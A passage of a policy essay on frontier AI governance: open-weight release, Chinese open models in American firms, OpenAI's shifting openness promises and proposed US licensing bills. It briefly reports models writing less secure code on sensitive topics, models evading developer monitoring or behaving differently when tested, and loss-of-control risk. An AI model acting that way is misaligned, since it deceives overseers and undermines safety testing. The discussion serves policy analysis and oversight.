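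The hardware plan is harder to carry out because released weights cannot be recalled. Chips already in use lack the required component and will run for years. Gomes compares the transition to the phase-out of ozone-destroying gases, when governments tolerated old equipment but held new production to stricter standards. But a copied model doesn't wear out as old refrigerators do, and it can run on any suitable chip outside the scheme. Small models can already run on consumer computers.

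The second difficulty is the rule against copying the most capable models. If such a model can run only on approved installations, its weights are no longer open in the usual sense. For the models that matter most, the hardware plan comes close to the restriction Gomes set out to replace.

A developer that withholds a model can still release it later, but a release can't be undone, which is a good reason to wait when nobody yet knows what the model can do. This irreversibility argument is strongest for the first open model to reach a dangerous level of ability. If five equally capable models are already on the internet, withholding a sixth adds very little protection. Waiting therefore works only if every developer near that level waits, and many of them are in China.

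### Chinese models in American companies

The joint House report, signed by the committees' Republican chairmen, describes how far American business already depends on Chinese open models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites the report's findings that Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models, and that the best American model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese ones. That ranking predates Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December. The committees attribute the popularity of Chinese models to low prices, easy customisation and performance close to the frontier.

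The chairmen compare the situation to that of Huawei and ZTE, Chinese companies whose cheap equipment spread through American telephone networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. They think AI could be worse because users can rename a downloaded model, alter it and build it into other products. Anysphere, for instance, built the flagship model of its Cursor programming tool on a Moonshot AI model, which became public only when an independent developer recognised the underlying model.

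Evidence from the companies suggests that their dependence is less severe than the comparison implies. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families but told investigators that it could replace most of them almost immediately. One model, embedded in a larger system, would take up to six months. The models run on American servers, which greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. Hidden behaviour is a more serious worry. The report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects, a fault that ordinary testing could easily miss.

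The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and the riskiest functions of critical infrastructure, and to have sellers list the models in their products. They also want an American programme to build open models. Such a programme would reduce dependence on China, but it would do nothing about misuse, which the same report lists among the main dangers, because an attacker can remove the safeguards from an American open model too.

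### Options between closed and open

Staged release means widening access in steps, so the developer can look for problems while it can still stop the release. Chinese companies have begun to do this with their strongest models. Abdullahi reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it completed safety work (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own servers on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). According to Maier (2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attacks and reduced it before releasing the weights.

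Twelve days is a short time to discover how people will misuse a model, and Moonshot had already committed to a date when the trial began. A more cautious version would make each step depend on test results, preferably checked by someone other than the developer. Staging is most useful for delaying the irreversible step until defenders have had time to act. Reducing a model's hacking skill does little if users can restore it with further training.

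Structured access leaves the weights with the developer, who gives different people different permissions. The public might use a model with strict safeguards, while security teams get a version that helps them search for flaws. Approved researchers might examine the model's internal workings. The developer can end any permission, so mistakes are easier to correct than after an open release. But users lose the independence that Airbnb has with Qwen, and outsiders can study only what the developer lets them see.

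Reserving the better version for selected institutions leaves a private company to decide which hospitals, universities and governments deserve it. An independent body could make those decisions under published rules and hear appeals from applicants it refused, which would give outsiders some control over access while keeping the weights secure. The body would still have no say over what the company trains next unless its powers also covered training.

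## How promises of open and shared AI have been reinterpreted since 2015

OpenAI has at different times published its research freely, released a model's weights in stages, and kept its best models on its own servers. Its leaders say all of this served one mission, while critics say they broke a promise. A lawsuit has made many of the founders' private emails public, so readers can compare them with the founders' public statements. Over the years they have used "open" and "benefits all of humanity" to refer to published research, wide access to products, shared wealth and, most recently, a public say in decisions.

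### What the founders promised

On 11 December 2015 OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a nonprofit laboratory that would build value "for everyone rather than shareholders". It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world. "Open" therefore meant published research, though OpenAI did not promise to publish everything. The founders also wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely".

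OpenAI's original announcement included the word "safely", but the version on its website today does not. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reposted the original text on launch day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same wording a day later. The change may date from the first week, because the blogger Scott Alexander quoted the shorter version on 17 December in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Removing the word worked against OpenAI, because it is some of the best public evidence that the founders never promised unlimited openness.

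Altman, one of the two co-chairs, went much further in a launch interview that Alexander quotes. The journalist Steven Levy asked whether OpenAI's work could surpass human intelligence. Altman said he expected so, "but it will just be open source and useable by everyone", and added that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone." Levy asked whether this would also empower a Dr Evil. Altman replied that many AIs, used by many people, would hold back the occasional bad actor, and that a single all-powerful AI would be worse.

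The founders' private plans were more guarded than their announcement, which mentioned none of Altman's proposals for controlling the technology and its release. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of their messages, begins in May 2015 with Altman suggesting a project whose technology "belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit". A month later he proposed that he, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and two other wealthy technologists should govern it. The five would decide what was good for the world when that was not obvious, and would keep discussing which work to open-source. In November he planned bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

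Four days after the launch, the philosopher Patrick Lin raised the question of whether the public would have a say, in remarks posted by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015). He noted that OpenAI wanted a good outcome for all, "but who gets to define what the good outcome is?" Altman's June plan would have left that decision to five people.

OpenAI made its most formal early commitments in its 2016 application for tax exemption, which the Associated Press described in *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, published by ABC News. OpenAI told the tax authorities that sharing its research publicly was "central to the mission". It said it would release software under open-source licences and had no plans to develop commercial products or enter joint ventures with companies. It also intended to keep ownership of its intellectual property,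 which later became very valuable. These were statements of intention, and a charity may change its plans if it reports the change. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who specialises in nonprofits, told the Associated Press that OpenAI had reported its changes.

### Alexander's objection and Sutskever's reply

Alexander's essay opens with a parable. In the 1920s a group of idealists worries that the first nation to get the atomic bomb will rule the world. They discover a bomb that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T car, and post the instructions to every household. Within a week, someone in each hemisphere has built the bomb wrongly and blown up that hemisphere.

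The argument behind the parable assumes that AI will have a "hard takeoff", going from far below human ability to far above it within weeks or months, and that such a system will be difficult to control. If both are true, giving everyone AI doesn't spread power, because there is hardly any time between the first useful system and one that nobody controls. A careless developer can also use whatever a careful one has published, which is close to Bostrom's worry about the leader's margin. Alexander accepts that openness makes sense if progress is slow and control is easy.

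He is less convincing about concentrated power. He argues that governments would break up an AI monopoly before it could threaten them, and that if AI advanced too fast for them to react, publishing it would be too dangerous anyway. This assumes that governments themselves can be trusted with the technology. He also thinks rule by a company would be tolerable compared with extinction. That may be true, but it would not reassure people who think both are likely.

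Alexander ended his essay by hoping that OpenAI had some process for deciding what to hold back. On 2 January 2016 an acquaintance sent the essay to Musk, who forwarded it to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, answered within the hour. He wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

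Sutskever added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". The email supports both sides of the later dispute. The leaders already expected to become less open when they had no products to protect, so they did not invent the idea later to justify making money. But they also valued openness partly as a way to hire people, and those people had heard Altman say that everything would be available to everyone.

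In March 2016 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, drafted a more candid public answer for a fact-checker at *Wired*. He wrote that giving away research was the best approach for now but might not be later, for example if a technology was dangerous. OpenAI would always be "giving away all the benefits of all of our research". Musk approved the wording. Within four months of the launch, OpenAI's leaders were prepared to promise unconditionally to share the benefits of their research, but no longer the research itself.

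### Money, the Charter and GPT-2

The next change came from the cost of computing. In July 2017 Sutskever guessed that the hardware for AGI would cost somewhat under $10 billion. According to OpenAI (2024), the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. Also in July 2017, Brockman sketched a path from nonprofit to for-profit company to government project, and put a question mark for the date of the last step.

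Musk and the others agreed that they needed a company but fell out over who would control it, and neither side made open research a condition. By OpenAI's account, Musk demanded majority equity, absolute control and the post of chief executive, and registered a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. The others refused, and he left in February 2018. Notes from August 2017 support part of this account, recording that Brockman and Sutskever would not accept any arrangement that gave one person lasting control of AGI.

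OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It says OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI was still publishing most of its research, but wrote that it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future. The Charter publicly stated the substance of Sutskever's email, so anyone who read it could see that OpenAI planned to publish less.

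The Charter also promises that if a careful project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI also promised to use its influence to prevent uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". All these commitments are meant to benefit humanity but give it no part in carrying them out. OpenAI would decide whether a rival was careful enough and which concentrations of power were undue.

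In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but held back the full version for fear of misuse. It released progressively larger versions over the following months and the complete weights in November. "Open" still meant that everyone would eventually get the model. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the fear "a misplaced worry" but says it led OpenAI to discover "iterative deployment", the policy of releasing successive systems gradually so that society can adapt to each.

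The staged release of GPT-2 ended with the weights publicly available, whereas the gradual release of a frontier model now ends with a product that runs on OpenAI's servers. The company released two open-weight models in 2025, but SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports that OpenAI's most powerful models remain closed.

In March 2019, a month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. Microsoft invested $1 billion, and The Fletcher School reports that its return was capped at 100 times that amount, or $100 billion. Anything above such caps would go to the nonprofit, and OpenAI expected this surplus to be far larger than everything it would owe investors and employees. In financial terms, "benefits all of humanity" now meant that a charity would own most of the wealth from AGI and use it for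 everyone.

The nonprofit's board would also control the company and govern any AGI it built, and directors with a financial stake could not vote where investors' interests conflicted with the mission. The board would exercise this control on the public's behalf, though the public had not chosen its members. The commitment to open source faded further in 2022, when OpenAI removed the "open source" wording from its founding certificate, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the later trial.

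### The fight over nonprofit control

In late 2024 investors put another $6.6 billion into OpenAI, on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it became a more conventional company without profit caps. That December OpenAI proposed making this change by having a public benefit corporation run the business, while the nonprofit would hold shares in it and fund charitable work in health care, education and science.

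In April 2025 a group of legal scholars, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. Their open letter, Not for Private Gain (2025), argues that the nonprofit's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and that building AGI is only a means to that purpose. A charity's directors owe the public a duty that an attorney general can enforce in court, whereas the directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh its social purpose against profit, and only shareholders can sue them for getting the balance wrong. The letter concludes that moving control from the nonprofit to a public benefit corporation would remove the public's only legal representative, and that no amount of money for good causes could make up for that.

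Under this version of the betrayal argument, a laboratory could keep all its research secret without betraying the public, provided that its directors answered to the public's interests. The public would have only limited say, since two elected officials from two American states would be acting for all of humanity, but that is more than it had over any other leading AI company.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Ten days later, in a letter to the California attorney general, OpenAI (2025) described its history as "continuous evolution in furtherance of its mission". The two attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead in October, on 20 conditions. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with what came before:

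| | 2019–2025 | Proposed, December 2024 | Agreed, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | In safety and security decisions only |
| Nonprofit's control | Over management | None | Appoints directors, can remove them and can halt releases |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Profits above the caps | Go to the nonprofit | No caps | No caps |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2% | About 9–19% | 26%, with a chance of more |
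| Promise to stop and assist a rival | Yes | No by default | Yes |

The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) describes the nonprofit as "retaining control" of the company. The nonprofit does appoint the company's directors, but the meaning of "control" had narrowed, as the meaning of "open" had earlier. When the deal closed, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board. Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any year, so a director who puts the mission first has some reason to fear removal.

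The public's financial share also changed. The nonprofit's 26 percent stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026. But the caps were meant for the extreme case in which AGI produces a large part of the world's income. In that case, they would have sent most of the fortune to the nonprofit, while under the new terms most of it goes to other shareholders. The nonprofit will also receive extra shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The campaigners fear that this could make the nonprofit favour speed when the public needs caution.

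Not for Private Gain (2026) gives some evidence of how the nonprofit uses its remaining powers. It cites testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's safety committee, that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model and met no resistance. But the campaigners found no sign that the committee had its own staff, and could not establish whether anyone had told it about the containment failures that preceded the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI also had a year to name a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board, and ten months after the deal it had not done so.

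### What Altman now promises

*Our principles*, which Altman published on 26 April 2026, begins with democratisation. He wants to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible", and he wants "democratic processes", not laboratories alone, to settle key decisions about AI. This goes further than the 2015 announcement and the Charter, which didn't offer the public a say. But Altman doesn't name any decision that OpenAI would hand over, or any body that would receive it.

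Altman is more specific about access, by which he means easy-to-use products backed by a lot of computing power. He suggests that governments may need new economic models to share wealth. The principles contain no promise to publish research or release model weights. Altman also reserves the right to trade some of users' freedom for safety in future, and promises to explain any change in the principles.

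In *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), Altman and Pachocki promised everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" and described a future in which many people and countries can "build, benefit, and hold power". A personal AGI on OpenAI's servers would give its owner a good deal of capability, but OpenAI would still decide what it could do and when to replace it. But Altman and Pachocki also called for outside constraints, including an international organisation, an idea OpenAI first raised in 2023. One of the organisation's goals would be to let the world slow frontier development when safety work needs time to catch up.

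### Broken promise or consistent aim?

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of abandoning the founding mission for profit. He wanted the court to remove the two men, undo the restructuring and make OpenAI honour its commitments to safety and open research. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury in Oakland deliberated for two hours and found unanimously that he had sued too late. DW reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims.

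The jury answered only questions about timing, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises (The Decoder, 2026). Musk called it a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeal may be difficult because, in the judge's view, when the time limit expired was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury (Fortune, 2026).

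OpenAI's main defence, made in a March 2024 post, is that its mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI" and that Musk knew this. The post quotes Sutskever's email and Musk's reply, "Yup", but its main text cuts the quotation off just before the remark about recruitment. OpenAI's lawyers also noted that Musk had set up his own AI company as a for-profit. These points damage Musk's claim that he was misled, but they count for much less against the public's complaint, because the public had not seen the emails.

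The charge that OpenAI betrayed its early statements is strongest on commerce. OpenAI told the tax authorities that it planned no commercial products, then became one of the world's largest sellers of AI. The record on open research is mixed. In his interview, Altman plainly promised to share everything, including systems beyond human ability, and OpenAI did not keep that promise. But the formal announcement was more careful, and in its 2018 Charter OpenAI said it expected to publish less.

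OpenAI is right that its leaders always meant to hold back dangerous work, but it is less convincing when it presents each change as a response to risk. In the emails of 2017, the need for money is almost the only reason given for the turn to profit. Secrecy since then has protected both the public and OpenAI's product, so it is hard to tell which reason mattered more. OpenAI had no commercial product to protect when it withheld GPT-2, which suggests that its safety concern was sincere at that point.

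OpenAI and its critics also both read later ideas back into its founding. OpenAI now says that it serves humanity by making useful tools widely available, but in 2015 it talked about research and said nothing about selling tools. Critics who accuse it of abandoning democratic control are also mistaken, because the founders never offered democratic control.

OpenAI's much-discussed removal of "safely" from its mission statement proves little. Fortune (2026) reported that the statement in OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 omitted the word, which every earlier filing had included. But the mission sentence in the 2018 Charter didn't contain it either, and the Charter discusses safety at length elsewhere.

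In a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He added that openness suited Meta because it did not make its money by selling access to models. A year later, in a letter about superintelligence, he said that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Yet in August 2026 SiliconANGLE still listed Meta among the companies urging American developers to release open weights. Zuckerberg could make his commitment conditional in a single letter because Meta had never been a charity, whereas OpenAI needed two attorneys general to agree not to object to its restructuring.

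## Licences to build and release frontier models

OpenAI and Meta could revise what they had said about openness because most of it was voluntary. Licensing takes part of the decision away from the company by requiring official permission before it trains or releases certain models. The public then has an indirect say through the legislators who write the rules and the officials who apply them. The United States has no such law, but by early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier models, one of which would create a full licensing system.

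### One model's path to a licence

Suppose a law combines the main American proposals and requires a licence for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company planning to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would know, before spending any money on training, that it needs a licence.

The company first submits a safety framework, a set of written procedures for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. For example, the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the company to state what level of ability it considers dangerous, how it will test for that ability, how it protects the weights from theft and how it will respond to an accident. A risk counts as catastrophic if the model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident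 must involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control.

Testers then try to make the finished model do dangerous things. One team might ask it to break into a simulated company network while another looks for signs that it evades its developer's monitoring. The testers may be government staff or employees of a government-approved private body.

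The regulator reads their report and grants the licence, refuses it or attaches conditions, such as reserving the model's full hacking ability for approved security teams. The standard for refusal is hard to set. Under the July text, a company's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. An official might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of an epidemic, and two honest officials could easily disagree.

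Suppose users find a reliable way around a model's safeguards after its release. If the model runs only on the company's servers, the regulator can suspend the licence and the company can take the model offline until it fixes the problem. If the company has published the weights, revoking the licence stops further sales, but every existing copy still works. The July text therefore lists publishing a model's weights among the changes that can require a new risk assessment, even if the model is already on sale.

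The FRONTIER Act requires licences for testers rather than for models. To get one, a tester submits its methods to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and shows that it is independent of the AI industry. It loses the licence if its methods become obsolete, or if models it has approved turn out to have inadequate protection. It can defend itself by showing that it found the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out, which gives testers a strong reason to document the faults they find.

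### Chips, training and release

Governments can require permission at several stages. American export controls already restrict who may buy the most advanced chips. Officials reviewing a chip licence can check the buyer, but they can only guess what the buyer will train. A 2024 Senate bill would have put chips, cloud computing and frontier models under a single AI Safety Review Office.

Officials decide whether to grant a training licence before the run starts. They can inspect the company's security and testing plans, and can stop a dangerous model from being built. But they have no model to test, so they must decide from the size of the run and from experience with earlier models. A refusal will therefore look speculative to the company and probably to a court.

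A release licence gives officials a finished model and real test results, so they can defend a refusal more easily than they could before the model was built. But by then the company has spent the money and has the model on its computers, where staff may be using it and thieves may be trying to steal it. A release licence is enough if the main worry is misuse by customers, but it comes too late if a model can do serious harm inside the laboratory.

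### From Altman's proposal to Amodei's

Altman made licensing prominent in May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to take the licence away. When asked how to set the threshold, he said that training compute would be the easiest measure but that he would prefer to measure capabilities. He said a compute threshold might have to fall as algorithms improved.

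Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) set out the case in detail in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and that models can spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, a register of frontier developers, a regulator with enforcement powers, and perhaps licences to release or even train models. Some of them worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and they acknowledged the risk that companies would capture the regulator.

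Licensing then lost support in Washington. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government came to worry more about overregulation and actively opposed state laws on frontier AI. Even Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had long warned about catastrophic risks, campaigned mainly for laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argues that a detailed law in 2023 or 2024 might have required the wrong precautions, because nobody knew then what form the dangers would take. Anthropic had seen this problem with its own voluntary policy. He warns that requirements of little value can take up 95 percent of the effort while the largest risks are left out. He changed his position after Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed that a model could threaten banks and critical infrastructure.

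Amodei's new plan is modelled on aviation, where an airline cannot fly a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified it. Frontier models would undergo mandatory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. A government agency or authorised private organisations could do the testing. The government could then block or reverse a release, but only on one of these four grounds and with protection against political favouritism. Amodei doesn't describe that protection. It matters because an official who can stop a company's main product can also threaten to do so for other reasons.

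Passing a test provides weaker assurance for an AI model than for an aircraft. Aircraft inspectors can rely on well-understood physics and decades of accident reports. AI models, unlike wings, also sometimes behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, goes further and proposes five elements for a law. Two of them, risk assessments and testing with audits, develop the June plan. The other three are evaluators who work inside the company, speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier, with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Amodei still rejects a halt to development, which he considers infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed some training, according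 to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

A fixed waiting period is easier to enforce than a judgement about risk, because officials need no special expertise to check it and can't quietly shorten it for a favoured company. But ninety days is needlessly long for a harmless model and may be too short for one that testers don't understand. The wait is therefore most useful if testers have full access throughout and can ask for more time. If it applied before release and only to closed models, it could also use up most of their lead over open models.

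### Three bills and the European rules

The FRONTIER Act began as a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* reports that the July version would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment and overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Trahan has since revised the draft without Obernolte's formal support. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Maloy is the only Republican formally backing any of the three.

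*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the American proposals. The table lists them alongside the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission has had the power to enforce for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

| | What triggers the duty | Who tests | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Training above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for larger companies (July text) | Licensed private bodies | Block dangerous models, but set no binding safety standards |
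| MONITOR Act | Releasing an advanced model | Private bodies | Refuse permission to release |
| SAFE AI Act | Using a frontier model internally or releasing it | Government evaluators inside the company | Set standards, block releases, issue emergency halts and limit the growth of capabilities |
| EU AI Act | Training above 10²⁵ operations, or a decision by the Commission | The developer, with checks by the Commission or its experts | Demand changes, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines |

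Only the MONITOR Act would require permission for every release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. That would still be a substantial change, because a statute can give companies the right to be given reasons for a decision and to appeal it, and the next president couldn't drop the requirement on their own.

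Under the European system, a developer can sell a model without prior approval. It must notify the Commission when the model passes the threshold, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. If the Commission later finds a problem, it can demand documents, examine the model and restrict its sale. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This system burdens developers of harmless models less than licensing would. However, some models could do irreversible damage in their first week, which refusing a licence could prevent but a fine the following year could not undo.

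Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three American bills. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. If an AI agent working for one company broke into another's network, the victim could seek damages from the developer without waiting for a regulator to act. A licence should not protect a company from being sued, because liability covers dangers that the tests missed. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) similarly argues that liability without a blanket exemption would give force to the other duties in another plan for frontier regulation, but somebody still has to turn the principle into a workable legal standard.

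Opinion on state laws also moved quickly. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and overridden state AI laws. None of the three December proposals overrides stronger state laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". With state laws still in force, companies would have more rules to follow, but a weak or captured federal agency would not be the only public check on them.

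### The shrinking threshold

A compute threshold stays fixed while the compute needed for a given ability falls. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If that continues, an ability that first required 10²⁶ operations will require 10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ after *t* years, or about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. A developer could then build an equally capable model with a thirty-sixth of the compute, which would put it below the threshold and leave the developer with no legal duty to tell anyone.

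At this rate, starting with a threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵, adds only about fifteen months before developers can reach the same ability without crossing it.

A fixed threshold of 10²⁶ training operations already misses some of the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, those models would not legally be frontier models. Kaplan also said that outsiders had usually overestimated Anthropic's training compute, so a regulator could not rely on public estimates to decide who is covered. One could still defend a fixed threshold by arguing that the law should concentrate on new dangers, since defenders may have had time to prepare by the time a model trained with less compute can do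 what the best one did two years earlier. But that argument does not cover models that advance the frontier while staying below the threshold.

The July text would make the problem worse. When reviewing the threshold, the Under Secretary must consider improvements in algorithms, which are a reason to lower it, but may only raise it. Reviews are required only every two years, and a change takes at least another 180 days to come into force. The European Commission can move its threshold in either direction. It can also designate a model that uses less compute if its capabilities are equivalent, and this power is probably the better safeguard.

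Anthropic's June framework would start with a threshold of 10²⁵, review it at least once a year and eventually switch to measuring capabilities, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A capability test targets the actual danger, but someone must run it before anyone knows whether the law applies, and a developer that wants to avoid regulation has little reason to test thoroughly.

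Most of the proposals also consider company size. In the July text, the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A lower tier starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending. Because a company must meet both conditions, a rich laboratory that sells nothing can avoid these duties. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a commentary on the earlier draft, gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the earlier draft applied a revenue test even to its basic category of frontier developer. Anthropic's framework avoids this gap by covering developers above its compute threshold that have either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending.

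A better trigger would cover the most capable models of any developer that spends above a set amount, regardless of how much compute each model used. A compute threshold could remain as a second trigger, to cover companies nobody has noticed. Small developers with unusually efficient methods would still escape both, and there is no easy way to catch them. Lowering the compute threshold enough to do so would also bring in universities and start-ups, which leads to the most common objection to licensing.

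### Will the largest companies benefit?

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. One worry is that expensive rules keep out competitors. A company with billions in revenue can afford lawyers, auditors and months of testing, while a start-up may run out of money before the regulator makes a decision. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that Amodei's June plan would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to protect its dominance.

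The size tests answer much of this objection. A company that has spent $10 billion on AI can afford an audit, and the training itself is a far greater barrier to newcomers. The objection becomes stronger if lawmakers keep lowering the compute threshold as training becomes more efficient and don't exempt small developers.

A draft bill from Anthropic suggests another danger, that a large company may help write rules that are too weak. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control. The draft leaves out automated AI research, the fourth danger in Amodei's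 June plan. It would also override some state laws.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) considers Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Much of the problem is the word "imminent", because officials may have good evidence that a model would help a terrorist build a weapon without knowing of any terrorist who is about to try. Anthropic replied that the draft reflected the framework it had published in June. Amodei's November principles are much stricter, so the company either changed its mind within six weeks or had asked Congress for less than it thought necessary.

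Anthropic's draft would also let laboratories pay their evaluators, provided that the fee did not depend on the result. But an evaluator who delivers an unwelcome report may still lose next year's contract. The regulator could avoid this by choosing the evaluator and paying it from a levy on all developers. Government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, don't depend on the laboratory for contracts, though some may hope to work there later.

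In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organisations asked Senate leaders to let the government, rather than companies, set binding safety standards. The FRONTIER Act falls short of this because it regulates how developers write and follow their own frameworks but sets no binding federal limits on the models. A developer could therefore follow its framework faithfully and still release a dangerous model.

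### Can an agency keep up?

Licensing depends on the regulator's ability to examine applications, and the Institute for Security and Technology points out that a testing requirement is likewise limited by the capacity of the agency behind it. In the United States that agency would probably be CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing advanced AI. If CAISI lacks the staff to examine every frontier model, it must either delay harmless releases or approve models it has barely tested, and companies and politicians will press it to approve them.

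There are roughly five frontier laboratories, which makes this easier to solve than it sounds. The institute thinks that, with so few applicants, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from nothing. A few hundred well-paid specialists might be enough, but Congress would have to fund salaries close to those at the laboratories, which it rarely does for civil servants.

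Writing the rules also takes time. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given ability will fall nearly fifteenfold in that time. Lawmakers could shorten the delay by giving temporary legal force to the tests that companies already accept voluntarily, then replacing them when better ones are available.

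The law also needs to say what happens when the agency misses its deadline for deciding on a licence. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an overwhelmed agency will end up approving applications it hasn't reviewed, but if it counts as refusal, officials can block a company without giving a reason. A sensible compromise would let the agency extend the deadline once, require it to explain the delay in writing, and then let the company go to court.

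### Models that never leave the company

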